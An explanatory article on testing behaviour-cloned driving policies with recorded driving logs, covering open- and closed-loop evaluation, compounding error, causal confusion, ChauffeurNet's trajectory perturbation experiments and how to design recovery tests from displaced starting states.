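# Testing driving policies on recorded data: recovery from perturbed trajectories and prediction of future motion

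## Driving logs, driving policies and the problem of drift

A driving policy is the program in a self-driving car that turns observations into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many policies learn by behaviour cloning, in which developers train a neural network on recordings of human drivers until its actions match theirs. Testing such a policy on public roads is slow and puts people at risk, so developers also test it on driving logs, which are recordings of real drives. A tester can displace the car from its recorded path and check whether the policy brings it back. The tester can also compare the future motion that the policy predicts for the car with what the driver did. A small error by a cloned policy can carry the car into situations that no recording covers, and both tests address this weakness.

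### What a log contains

The logs of nuPlan, a planning benchmark from the company Motional, are typical. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The logs contain camera images, lidar scans (distances measured with laser pulses) and a map of lanes, crosswalks and stop lines. They also contain the tracked positions, headings, sizes and speeds of the road users around the ego vehicle, the car that made the recording and that the policy will control in the test. An earlier paper, *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), also lists the ego vehicle's location and steering inputs. The full sensor data take up more than 200 terabytes, so Motional released only 128 hours of them. For the other nine tenths of the driving, a tester has tracks and maps but no images.

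Some of the data in these logs is inferred. Motional's software computed the tracks after the drive and could use later frames as well as earlier ones, so the tracks are cleaner than those a car computes on the road. The software also inferred the state of traffic lights from the traffic, marking a light green if cars were crossing the junction in that direction. Motional left out night and heavy rain, which would have spoiled the tracks. Good results on these logs therefore don't show how well a policy would drive in those conditions or with less accurate tracks.

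It also matters who was driving. Motional used human drivers throughout, while several other datasets mix manual and automated driving. *PAVE* (2025), a dataset of over 140 hours from production cars such as the Tesla Model Y and the NIO ET7, labels every frame as manual or automated. Without that label, a tester may unknowingly compare a policy with another policy, including its mistakes, instead of a human driver.

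Policies take different inputs from the log. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists camera images, lidar, radar, maps, route commands and the ego vehicle's own motion among them. The policy may output steering and throttle, or waypoints, which are positions the car should occupy at given future times. A policy that outputs waypoints needs a controller to follow them. In nuPlan, the controller tracks the planned path and a simple model of vehicle motion then computes where the car ends up, so a nuPlan driving score depends on both the policy and the controller.

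### One curve, two evaluations

Suppose the ego vehicle is following a left-hand curve in a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the policy steers slightly too little. The policy's waypoint for one second ahead lies 20 centimetres outside the path the human driver took.

Open-loop evaluation scores a policy's outputs on recorded inputs, and those outputs do not affect what the policy receives next. Suppose the policy errs by 20 centimetres on one frame. The tester records the error and moves on to a later frame, which shows the road from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane, so the earlier error does not carry over. If the policy errs by 20 centimetres each time, the average error after five seconds is still 20 centimetres, which looks small.

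In closed-loop evaluation the policy drives, in simulation or on the road, and each action changes its next input. One such run from a given starting state is called a rollout. After the first second the car really is 20 centimetres too far out, and the next observation comes from that position. Two policies with the same open-loop score could respond differently here. A good policy steers in a little harder, while one that repeats its mistake is 40 centimetres out after two seconds and 60 after three. A car 1.8 metres wide has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so under the second policy it crosses the line soon after the fourth second.

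Closed-loop simulation must also specify how other road users move. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. If the policy slows down in the curve where the human did not, a car close behind drives into it. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work in which replayed traffic accounted for the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation.

The alternative is reactive traffic, in which simulated road users respond to the ego vehicle. In nuPlan, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule that sets acceleration from a desired speed and the time gap to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded motion, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule with learned agents, on the grounds that they behave more like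 people.

The choice between log replay and reactive traffic changes the scores considerably. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scores 90 out of 100 on nuPlan with log replay and 83 with reactive traffic. The planner may handle interaction badly, but in the same comparison the score for the human driver's own recorded path, followed by a controller, also falls, from 93.5 to 80.3. The recorded path is the same in both tests, so its score presumably falls because the simulated cars no longer do what the driver was responding to. A closed-loop score therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of traffic was used.

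### Why a small error can grow

The training data for the policy that ran wide in the curve contained no views of the lane from 40 centimetres off centre. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the human driver always kept near the centre of the road, the policy has no example of how to return from the side. It therefore makes larger errors there, which carry it into situations even less like its training data, and it drifts further. Careful drivers make this worse because they leave fewer corrections in the log to copy.

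Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost of a run of T steps under the policy π, and J(π\*) is the same quantity for the human driver. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The term ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the human's, averaged over the states the human visited, so a tester can estimate it from a log. T is squared because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability of about ε each time, and can spoil up to T steps.

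For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds for a policy that acts ten times a second, the expected excess cost is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if each error affects only the step where it occurs. If errors compound, the bound allows up to 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as much at the same accuracy on the log.

The figure of 10 is a worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the bound with a policy that never recovers from its first mistake and incurs the full cost at every step from then on. With these numbers, that policy has about a 9.5 per cent chance of making a mistake during the run, and even its expected cost is only about 4.9.

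Most driving errors are easier to recover from than that, and for such cases Ross and colleagues prove a second bound: the excess cost is at most uTε. Here u is an upper limit on the extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small on a wide empty road but may not be beside a lorry. However, the ε in this second bound is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and an ordinary log does not contain those states.

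Both bounds also count each action as either right or wrong, but steering angles are continuous. A policy almost never reproduces the expert's angle exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the first bound gives no useful limit. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, instead measure how far the policy's actions are from the expert's, and their result is worse than quadratic. They construct systems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even there, for any imitator that is also smooth and deterministic and acts only on the current state, the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

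The demonstrations fit two different systems, and corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. The learner cannot determine which system it is in. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually outperformed every learned policy tested.

These cases are constructed, and real driving may not resemble them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, also prove that the exponential growth in error can be avoided. In stable systems, the policy must carry out a long enough sequence of actions before observing again. In less stable systems, noise must be added while the expert is demonstrating, so that the data include corrections. A driving policy that plans several seconds of waypoints but replans at every step does not meet the first condition, because it carries out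 only the beginning of each plan. Adding noise to demonstrations is closer to what driving developers need, but ordinary logs do not contain such demonstrations.

Some evidence suggests that drift matters for current policies too. In *RoaD*, Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025) took a camera-based policy trained by behaviour cloning, let it drive in a simulator while nudging it towards the human's path, and then trained it further on those rollouts. In scenarios new to the policy, its driving score rose by 41 per cent and collisions fell by 54 per cent. This suggests that a good share of its earlier failures came from states its training data had not covered.

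### Braking for the wrong reason

A policy can also match the human closely on the log by relying on the wrong cue. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes how this happens at a stop sign when the inputs include the car's own past motion. The human brakes over several seconds, and in nearly every frame falling speed predicts more braking, so a network can learn to brake whenever the car is already slowing and ignore the sign.

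In open-loop evaluation, the rule works. When the human brakes, the recorded speed falls and the policy predicts further braking. Its predictions are wrong only in the few frames around the moment when the human first touches the pedal. In closed loop, the past speed results from the policy's own actions. The policy approaches the sign at a steady speed, which gives it no cue to brake, so it drives past the sign without stopping.

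*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies this kind of failure, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on its cause. It cites an earlier experiment in a video-game city, where researchers trained the same network with and without the car's past positions. The version with the history predicted held-out human driving better (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989; lower is better). But when it drove, it covered little more than half as much distance as the other version and collided about twice as often, although the collision counts varied a lot.

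The problem persists in SparseDrive, a published planner that Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited in *CADET*. They removed road users from its internal representation one at a time and measured how far the plan moved. On average, road users that could physically affect the ego vehicle moved the plan 9.5 times as much as those that could not. That is reassuring, but in individual frames an irrelevant road user moved it as much as a relevant one. The exact ratio deserves some caution because they used their own geometric rule to decide which road users were relevant. More important for testers, suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres. A tester who looked only at those measures would hardly have noticed that the planner had stopped relying on irrelevant road users.

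### The two tests

A test for drift or causal confusion has to make the policy leave the recorded path. In a recovery test, the tester changes the ego vehicle's recorded position, heading, speed or past path and lets the policy drive from there. This can show whether the policy gets back to safe, normal driving within stated limits of time and distance, starting from states the human driver never visited. In a prediction test, the tester feeds the policy recorded inputs and compares its waypoints with the recorded future. This can show how closely the policy matches the human in states the human did visit, though a close match is weak evidence that the policy can drive.

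## ChauffeurNet: one study with all three tests

In 2018 Bansal and colleagues, at the self-driving car company Waymo, ran a recovery test and a prediction test on the same policies. In a third test, which combined the two, the policy predicted a path from a displaced position but did not drive it. The results conflicted, because a policy that never recovered from a displacement predicted human driving more accurately than one that always recovered.

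Developers still train policies in much the same way. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) calls perturbing expert trajectories "the established response" to the lack of recoveries in driving logs, and gives ChauffeurNet as its first example.

### A network that plans from drawings

ChauffeurNet is a neural network that receives drawings of the road instead of camera images. A separate perception system detects the road users and traffic lights around the car. Software draws the scene from above as a set of images, each covering 80 by 80 metres at 20 centimetres per pixel. The images show lanes, crosswalks, stop signs, speed limits, traffic lights, the intended route, and boxes for other road users. One image shows the car's own positions over up to the past eight seconds as a trail of dots. The network uses these images to predict ten waypoints, 0.2 seconds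 apart, and a controller turns them into steering and acceleration.

Bansal and colleagues trained ChauffeurNet on about 60 days of continuous human driving. The paper gives the number of examples as 26 million in one place and 30 million in another. The team left out long periods when the car stood still, and they also left out highway driving because the drawings reach only 64 metres ahead.

### Displacing the car in the training data

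The human drivers in these logs rarely needed to recover from anything, so Bansal and colleagues made artificial recoveries out of ordinary driving. The method, trajectory perturbation, has six steps:

1. Take a stretch of recorded path with the car's current position in the middle, and hold the start and end where they are.
2. Move the midpoint by a random distance of up to 0.5 metres along each axis, and turn the car there by a random angle of up to 60 degrees either way.
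3. Fit a smooth path through the start, the displaced midpoint and the end.
4. Discard the path if it bends more sharply than a set limit.
5. Keep it even if it hits another road user or leaves the road.
6. In training, give the example one tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the network does not learn to drive like this in general.

The first half of the new path gives the car's past positions, and the second half is the path the network should predict. The network therefore trains on examples in which the car has drifted off its original path and the correct prediction is a return to it.

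A sideways shift of half a metre is modest, since the 1.8-metre car in the earlier example would still have 35 centimetres to spare in its 3.5-metre lane. But if a car with a turning radius of 6 metres points 60 degrees away from its lane, it moves another 3 metres sideways before it is parallel to the lane again, however slowly it drives. The limit on curvature presumably removed many of these cases. Bansal and colleagues give neither the limit nor the number of paths it removed, so the 60-degree range is a poor guide to the headings that the network trained on.

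The drawings make these perturbations easy to generate, because the software can redraw the same map and boxes from the car's new position. Bansal and colleagues note that perturbations would be difficult to generate with raw sensor data. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) did it for camera images by building a 3D model of each scene and rendering new views from it. They also compared paths that lead back towards the human driver's position, as in ChauffeurNet, with paths from a rule-based planner. The planner's paths generally made better training data, so the human's path, though convenient, may not be the best target for a displaced car.

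Current versions also use different displacements. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance system openpilot, shifts 70,000 recorded frames sideways by up to 1 metre but turns the car by only a few degrees. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024), which trains simulated traffic, warns that the method is difficult to apply to scenes with pedestrians and cyclists, and that handcrafted recoveries may make behaviour less realistic.

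### Past motion and the added losses

Perturbed examples do not solve the stop-sign problem, in which a network learns to brake because the car is already braking, so Bansal and colleagues also used past-motion dropout. In half of the training examples, they erased the car's past positions and left only the current one. In those examples, the network could not extrapolate from past motion and had to predict braking from the rest of the scene. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) uses a version of this technique as a baseline for newer methods.

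They also changed what training rewards. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and the ordinary imitation losses measure how far the predicted position, heading and speed are from the human's. Bansal and colleagues added what they call environment losses, which depend on the surroundings. The collision loss for one future time step is

L = (1/WH) Σ B(x,y) · Obj(x,y)

Here W and H are the width and height of the image in pixels, and the sum runs over all pixels. B(x,y) is the network's estimate of the probability that the car covers pixel (x,y) at that time. Obj(x,y) is 1 if another road user covered the pixel in the log and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero if the car's predicted position overlaps no other road user. A second loss penalises overlap with pixels outside the road. A third penalises the car for leaving a car-width strip along the target path, regardless of its speed.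 Two more train the network to predict the motion of other road users and the outline of the road.

The collision loss depends on the perturbed examples. The human drivers had no collisions, so a network that copies them well soon has a collision loss near zero and learns nothing more from it. Perturbed paths that run into other cars still produce a loss the network can learn from, which is why step 5 keeps them.

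They also create a conflict, because in those examples the imitation losses reward the network for copying a path into a collision. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. The first halved the weight of the imitation losses in every example. The second, imitation dropout, switched them off in a random half of the examples. The average weight is the same, but with imitation dropout the network trains on some examples using only the losses based on its surroundings.

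### Five models and a curve

Bansal and colleagues trained five models, M0 to M4, to measure the effect of each change. All five did well in simple situations such as red lights, stop signs and lane following. They differed in three harder situations, each with 20 variants. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 20, converted from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Training | Recovers before a curve | Passes a parked car | Slows for a slow car |
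|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation with past-motion dropout | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed examples | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | 10 | 8 | 19 |
| M3 | M2 with half the imitation weight | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 20 | 18 | 17 |

In the recovery test, the car started on the approach to a curve, at varying positions and speeds. Each variant had a different heading error and distance from the lane centre. The model then drove in closed loop, and the software redrew the scene from each new position.

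M0 recovered in none of the 20 runs. M1 and M2 recovered in the ten with lower starting speeds, and M3 and M4 recovered in all 20. M1 differs from M0 only in its perturbed examples, so those examples account for the first ten recoveries. Adding the environment losses at full imitation weight produced no further recoveries. Halving the imitation weight then produced the other ten, which Bansal and colleagues believe happened because the added losses counted for more. The results fit that explanation, but the study didn't test it separately.

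With 20 runs per situation, a gap as small as 11 against 8 may be chance, but 0 against 10 is hard to attribute to chance. The recovery test also did not distinguish M3 from M4, but in the parked-car test M3 hit the car in nine runs and M4 in two. Some of those variants began at such high speed that even a perfect driver might have hit the car, so M4's two collisions do not measure its absolute skill. M4 did worse than M3 behind a slow car, where in two runs M4 steered around the car and grazed the left edge of the road.

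*Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues, 2021) tests the step from M0 to M1 on a larger scale. It rebuilds the method with a different network and without the environment losses, using 100 hours of driving in Palo Alto as training data. In closed-loop simulation, the perturbed examples cut the normalised count of off-road events from 1,618 to 82 and collisions by about two thirds, so the benefit of perturbation is not limited to one curve or one company's network. However, the penalty for discomfort more than doubled.

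Their results are less favourable to past-motion dropout. The policy with perturbed examples and no access to past motion had 567 collisions and off-road events in total. With past motion and dropout, the total was 843, mostly because of more collisions from behind. Dropout apparently did not remove all the harm that past motion can do. The ChauffeurNet experiments can't test this because all five models used dropout. But Bansal and colleagues checked M4 for the original problem by removing the stop signs from 20 scenarios and the other vehicles from another 20. M4 behaved correctly in every scenario, both before and after the removal, so it was at least responding to the sign.

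Scheel and colleagues also argue that the perturbations are hard to design well. Their method trains the policy in closed loop, so the policy produces its own deviations, and it reached a count of 260 without artificial perturbations.

### Why the prediction scores reversed the ranking

For the open-loop test, Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between each predicted waypoint and the recorded one in 10,000 examples of human driving. M0 had lower errors than M4. A tester with only this result would have chosen M0, which never recovered before the curve and passed the parked car in 4 of 20 runs.

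Bansal and colleagues show the errors only in a chart, whose axis is marked from 0 to 4 pixels (0.8 metres), so the gap between the models is probably a fraction of a metre. Still, the model that drives better has the larger error.

M0 was trained only to match the human's path in recorded situations, which is exactly what the test measured. M4 was trained without the imitation losses half of the time, and its other losses rewarded it for staying clear of obstacles regardless of what the human had done. If the human passed a parked van with 40 centimetres to spare and M4 planned to leave 60, M4's plan would arguably be safer, but the extra 20 centimetres would count as an error. None of the 10,000 examples started from a displaced position, so M0's inability to recover from one did not affect its score.

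Several things changed between M0 and M4, so the comparison does not show which of them raised the error. *AlignDrive* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its planner did not have the lowest distance error on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, but the paper claims the best closed-loop results in the CARLA simulator. The paper attributes the distance error partly to its training data, which included extra road users and target paths altered to suit them. This explanation is plausible, but it also favors the paper's own planner.

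Bansal and colleagues then repeated the open-loop test on perturbed examples, using the fitted return path as the correct answer. This time they compared M0 with M1. M0 had larger errors, and its predicted paths tended to veer off instead of leading back. M1 had also done better in the closed-loop test, with ten recoveries to M0's none.

The ranking held because the perturbed examples start from the kind of position where M0 fails. M0's first prediction from the displaced position is already wrong, so the weakness appears without several seconds of driving and accumulated errors. A tester can therefore learn something about recovery without a simulator, as long as the inputs show the displaced position and the target is a sensible way back.

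M1 had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on return paths made in the same way. A policy that came back safely but more gradually than the fitted curve would have scored badly. Bansal and colleagues also left M4 out, so it is unknown whether M4 would have done better than M1 on the perturbed examples, as it did in the closed-loop runs.

### What the study leaves unmeasured

ChauffeurNet also predicts the motion of other road users. One part of the network, PerceptionRNN, estimates how likely each pixel is to contain another road user at each future step. Bansal and colleagues show examples of its predictions two seconds ahead on logged drives, but they report prediction error only for the ego vehicle.

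M4 recovered in all 20 variants, but Bansal and colleagues created them all from one situation they had designed, so the recovery rate is not an estimate of how often M4 would recover on the road. They don't state how far from the lane centre the car started or how soon it had to return to count as recovered, so another team could not repeat the test exactly or compare its own policy with M4.

The top-down drawings also made the task easier because they show lane lines and boxes as clearly from a displaced position as from the lane centre. On a real road, the car's cameras would have an unfamiliar view after the drift, and the perception system might make new mistakes. The recovery test measured planning without these possible perception errors.

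The researchers also tested M4 in a real car. According to *Learning to Drive*, a post on Waymo's website, it drove a Chrysler Pacifica minivan on a private test track, and videos show it following a curved lane, stopping at stop signs and turning. Neither the post nor the paper reports how far it drove or how many interventions it needed. Bansal and colleagues list remaining faults, including turns too wide for the road layout and over-aggressive driving in rare situations, and concede that the model was not yet fully competitive with other planning methods. Waymo kept its existing planner, which combined machine learning with explicit reasoning and had been tested over 10 million miles on public roads.

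## Choosing how far to displace the vehicle, and in what way

A recovery rate means little unless the reader knows what the policy had to recover from, which Bansal and colleagues did not report for their curve test. Before running a test, the tester has to decide what to change about the car's state, by how much, at what point in the drive, and how to pick the individual displacements. The tester also needs to know which displacements the policy's training included, because many policies are trained on some.

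### What to change

The simplest change is to shift the car sideways, for example to 50 centimetres left of where the human drove, while keeping it parallel to the lane. This resembles the slow drift seen in cloned policies. On a straight road, however, a policy that makes no correction stays 50 centimetres off, so the test has to require the car to return to the path, not just avoid a crash.

If the policy ignores a heading error Δψ, a car travelling at speed v keeps drifting sideways at v · sin Δψ. At 15 m/s, an error of 3 degrees gives 15 × 0.052 = 0.79 m/s. The car in the earlier example had 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after about 1.1 seconds. At 5 m/s, the same error takes more than three seconds to carry it over the line. With an error of 20 degrees at 15 m/s, it crosses in less than a fifth of a second. A range of heading errors is therefore hard to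 interpret without the corresponding speeds.

Changing the speed tests whether the policy brakes for the road ahead when its own motion gives it no cue, which was the problem at the stop sign. Some recent policies still depend heavily on past motion. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a planner built on a vision-language model by removing one input at a time on 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's past motion shifted the plan lengthwise roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras. The ratio was about 12 on a second sample of 120 clips with roadworks, dense pedestrian traffic and other unusual events. The images had much more relative influence on the plan's sideways movement, so a tester who only displaces the car sideways could miss the dependence on past motion.

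A tester can also leave the car where it was and change only its past path or some other part of its recorded state. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised the steering angle in their planner's input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians during a left turn, and the planned path left the road. This kind of test is more of a diagnosis than a recovery test, since the car is still on the human's path, but it can help explain why a policy fails the other tests.

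### The starting pose

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, gives a formula for a start that is offset sideways by Δy and turned by Δψ:

x = x₀ − Δy · sin ψ₀

y = y₀ + Δy · cos ψ₀

ψ = ψ₀ + Δψ

Here (x₀, y₀) is a point on the lane centre and ψ₀ is the direction of the lane there. If the lane runs at 30 degrees to the x axis and Δy is 1 metre, the car moves by −0.5 metres in x and +0.87 metres in y. This moves the car to the left if angles increase anticlockwise, but to the right in some simulators, where angles increase clockwise. Plotting a few starting positions before running hundreds can catch a displacement in the wrong direction.

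With a driving log, the tester can measure the displacement from the car's recorded pose instead of from the lane centre. If the human was driving 30 centimetres right of centre, a shift of 30 centimetres to the left puts the car in the middle of the lane, and the policy has nothing to recover from. Either reference works as long as the tester reports which one they used.

### Whether the car can get back

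The size of a displacement does not by itself determine how hard the test is. Suppose the car starts a distance d from its path, parallel to it, and has to be back on it after T seconds. A fifth-order polynomial is the simplest polynomial that starts and ends with no sideways speed and no sideways acceleration:

y(t) = d · (1 − 10s³ + 15s⁴ − 6s⁵), where s = t/T

Differentiating twice gives the sideways acceleration, which peaks at 5.77 · d/T². The table gives this peak in m/s².

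| Offset | Back in 1 s | Back in 2 s | Back in 3 s | Back in 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 1 m | 5.8 | 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 2 m | 11.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.46 |
| 3 m | 17.3 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.69 |

If the vehicle is displaced by 1 metre, returning in three seconds requires a sideways acceleration of 0.64 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. Returning in one second requires 5.8 m/s², an emergency swerve that is near the tyres' limit on a dry road and probably beyond it on a wet one. At low speed, the car reaches its steering limit before its tyre limit. At 5 m/s, a sideways acceleration of 5.8 m/s² requires a turning radius of about 4.3 metres, which is too tight for a car with a minimum turning radius of 6 metres.

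Combining displacements also makes recovery harder. If the car at 15 m/s starts 1 metre out and also points 3 degrees further outwards, the polynomial needs an extra term for the initial sideways speed. The peak sideways acceleration for a three-second return rises from 0.64 to about 1.7 m/s², and the car drifts another third of a metre outwards before it starts to come back. The drift may matter more than the acceleration if there is a lorry in the next lane.

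Speed changes need a similar check. A car braking at 4 m/s² stops from 15 m/s in 28 metres and from 18 m/s in about 41 metres. If the tester raises the speed from 15 to 18 m/s when the car is 30 metres from a stop line, even a perfect policy crosses the line unless it brakes harder than 4 m/s². Some of ChauffeurNet's parked-car runs had this problem.

A tester should discard impossible starts, including those that put the car inside another vehicle or off the road, but should keep count of them. They are most common in narrow streets and dense traffic, so the remaining starts are easier overall than the drives they came from.

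### When to displace the car, and how to pick the displacements

A tester who picks moments at random will mostly pick straight roads. Kieto recorded 448 short drives in CARLA with a procedure that balanced left turns, right turns and straight crossings. Even so, 89 per cent of the resulting training examples showed straight driving, because each recording consisted mostly of the approach to the junction and the road after it. It makes more sense to choose moments by situation, such as the approach to a bend or a row of parked cars, and to report results for each situation separately. The recording must include enough driving before the chosen moment to supply a past path, and enough after it for the car to return.

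The moments at which the vehicle is displaced should not be chosen based on the failures of any policy in the comparison. Cheng and colleagues built a set of hard scenarios by running PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and keeping the 20 of each type on which it did worst. PDM-Closed scored 90 on random scenarios and 65 on the hard ones, while their own learned planner, PlanTF, fell only from 86 to 73. They took this as a sign that rule-based planners generalise poorly to rare situations, but it is weak evidence for that because the selection guaranteed a low score for PDM-Closed.

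Drawing displacements at random takes the fewest runs to cover many combinations of offset, heading and speed, and it suits a tester who wants a single average score. But that average depends on the distribution they are drawn from. If most of the displacements are small, a policy that fails on every large one can still score well.

A grid takes more runs, since seven offsets, five headings and three speeds make 105 starts for every chosen moment. But it shows the tester where recovery fails. For example, a policy might recover from a 1-metre offset at any speed but from a 2-metre offset only at low speed. A grid also gives two policies identical starts, which makes small differences between them easier to trust. NAVSIM v2, a benchmark that scores policies from both recorded and displaced starts, uses a grid for the positions.

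The third option is to use the policy's own errors. *Interpretable Motion Planner for Urban Driving via Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (2023) did this in training, adding samples based on the current policy's mistakes after every pass through the data. It also displaced starts at random, and an optimiser computed the return path in both cases. In a test, the tester would let the policy drive until it strays and then restart it from there. These states matter most in practice, but each policy gets a different test, and a good policy produces few hard starts. The tester could address this by collecting the states where several policies strayed and starting every policy from all of them.

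I would use a grid for the main result, and add pooled policy errors if the simulator is good enough to produce them.

### Rebuilding the past path

Most policies take the car's own recent motion as an input, so a displaced car needs a past that leads to its new position. Suppose the tester moves the car 1 metre to the left but leaves its recorded past unchanged. If the positions are a tenth of a second apart, the last step implies a sideways speed of 10 m/s, which no car can reach. The policy may then fail because of the strange input rather than the displacement.

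The same mistake does more harm in training. The jump in the history is exactly as large as the displacement, so a network can learn to measure the jump and steer back by that amount, whatever the road looks like. Such a policy would pass a test with the same flaw but fail in real driving, where a car drifts gradually and its history contains no jump.

Moving the whole past along with the car removes the jump. After a purely sideways shift, this gives a believable history of a car that has been driving off-centre for a while, but after a turn it does not. At 15 m/s, two seconds of history is 30 metres long, so turning the car and its history by 3 degrees swings the far end 1.6 metres to the side. Turning them by 20 degrees swings it more than 10 metres, perhaps through a building. The recorded velocity must also turn with the car, because if it still points along the lane, the input describes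 a car sliding sideways.

There are several ways to build a consistent past:

- Cheng and colleagues add noise to the car's current state and smooth the earlier states to fit.
- *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) changes the acceleration and curvature behind a recorded path and recomputes the positions from them, because shifting the positions directly can describe motion that no real vehicle could make.
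- Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, the paper behind NAVSIM v2, take the past from the nearest path in a collection of human drives. They reject paths that differ from the recorded driver's by more than 1 m/s in speed, 1 m/s² in acceleration or 20 degrees in heading.
- Tian and colleagues make the car drive to the displaced position in simulation and use that drive as its past.

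Where a simulator is available, the last method is the most convincing because the surrounding traffic also has time to respond to the car's new path. Borrowed human paths look natural but only reach places where humans tend to drive, so they suit moderate displacements better than extreme ones.

### PlanTF: small details, large effects

Developers also use these techniques to make training data, and the resulting policies are sensitive to details of the method. Cheng and colleagues trained several planners on a million frames from nuPlan, with and without noise added to the car's state, then ran each in closed loop on 280 scenarios under log replay. One planner received only the car's position and heading. Its score rose from 71.9 to 74.3 with the noise alone, and to 86.0 when they also recomputed all coordinates relative to the displaced car.

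That second step matters because, when the planner drives, its input always places the car at the origin. Without the step, the training examples place the car slightly away from the origin, and the planner learns to recover from a situation that never occurs in use. A tester can make the same mistake, so the displaced input should go through exactly the same processing as a normal one.

A planner that received the car's past motion did not benefit from augmentation, scoring 65.8 without it and 65.1 with it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this planner simply extrapolates from the past motion. That is plausible, but its only augmented version also used a computed return path as its target, and that change lowered the scores of two other planners (from 86.0 to 81.4 in the case above). The noise on its own might therefore have helped a little.

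ChauffeurNet relied on a computed return path, but Cheng and colleagues got better results with the human's original path as the target than with a computed one. They suggest that the controller can correct small deviations. They do not give the size of their noise, so it is hard to say how large a deviation their advice covers, but it seems unlikely to hold for a car 2 metres off its path.

### SimScale and RoaD: recovery data with camera images

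Tian and colleagues' SimScale data contain much larger displacements. The car first follows an altered path for four seconds, which is one planning horizon. It finishes as much as 2 metres to the side of the recorded position and as much as 20 metres ahead of or behind it, with a heading within 20 degrees of the human's. The altered paths come from a set of 16,384 typical human paths, and the software discards those that lead to collisions or off the road. The car then drives for another four seconds, either back towards the human's position or along a path from PDM-Closed. Tian and colleagues generated 147,000 scenes with return paths and 237,000 with PDM-Closed's paths.

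Tian and colleagues added these scenes to the training data of three planners, one of them in two sizes, and tested them on NAVSIM v2. The table shows the score of the best version of each, out of 100.

| Planner | Recorded starts, before → after | Displaced starts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | 61.3 → 66.3 | 39.2 → 44.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 66.7 → 67.5 | 40.5 → 46.8 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 67.1 → 72.4 | 55.8 → 63.4 |
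| GTRS-Dense, larger | 70.4 → 72.5 | 58.5 → 65.4 |

The overall scores, which combine both columns, rose by 5.1 to 8.6 points, but comfort declined. On displaced starts, one of DiffusionDrive's two comfort measures fell from 72.8 to 31.9. Tian and colleagues attribute some of the decline in comfort to the limits of PDM-Closed.

RoaD, the method of Garcia-Cobo and colleagues, trains a policy on its own guided drives, so the displacements come from the policy's errors. At each step, the policy proposes 64 paths, and the software follows the one closest to the human's over the next two seconds. If that path is on average more than 3 metres from the human's, the software gradually blends it into the human's path.

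The 41 per cent gain mentioned earlier is the increase in average distance between incidents, from 0.44 to 0.63 kilometres. The share of scenarios in which the policy was responsible for a collision fell from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent. Most of the benefit came from steering the policy towards the human's path. When Garcia-Cobo and colleagues trained it on its own drives without this guidance, the distance was only 0.48 kilometres, which suggests that a policy learns little from its own mistakes unless it is shown a better way to continue.

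### When the test repeats the training

If a policy was trained on sideways shifts of up to 1 metre, passing a test that shifts the vehicle by 1 metre shows that the training worked, but not that the policy can recover from other errors. The policy may have learned to steer back to the lane in general, or only to correct for that kind of start.

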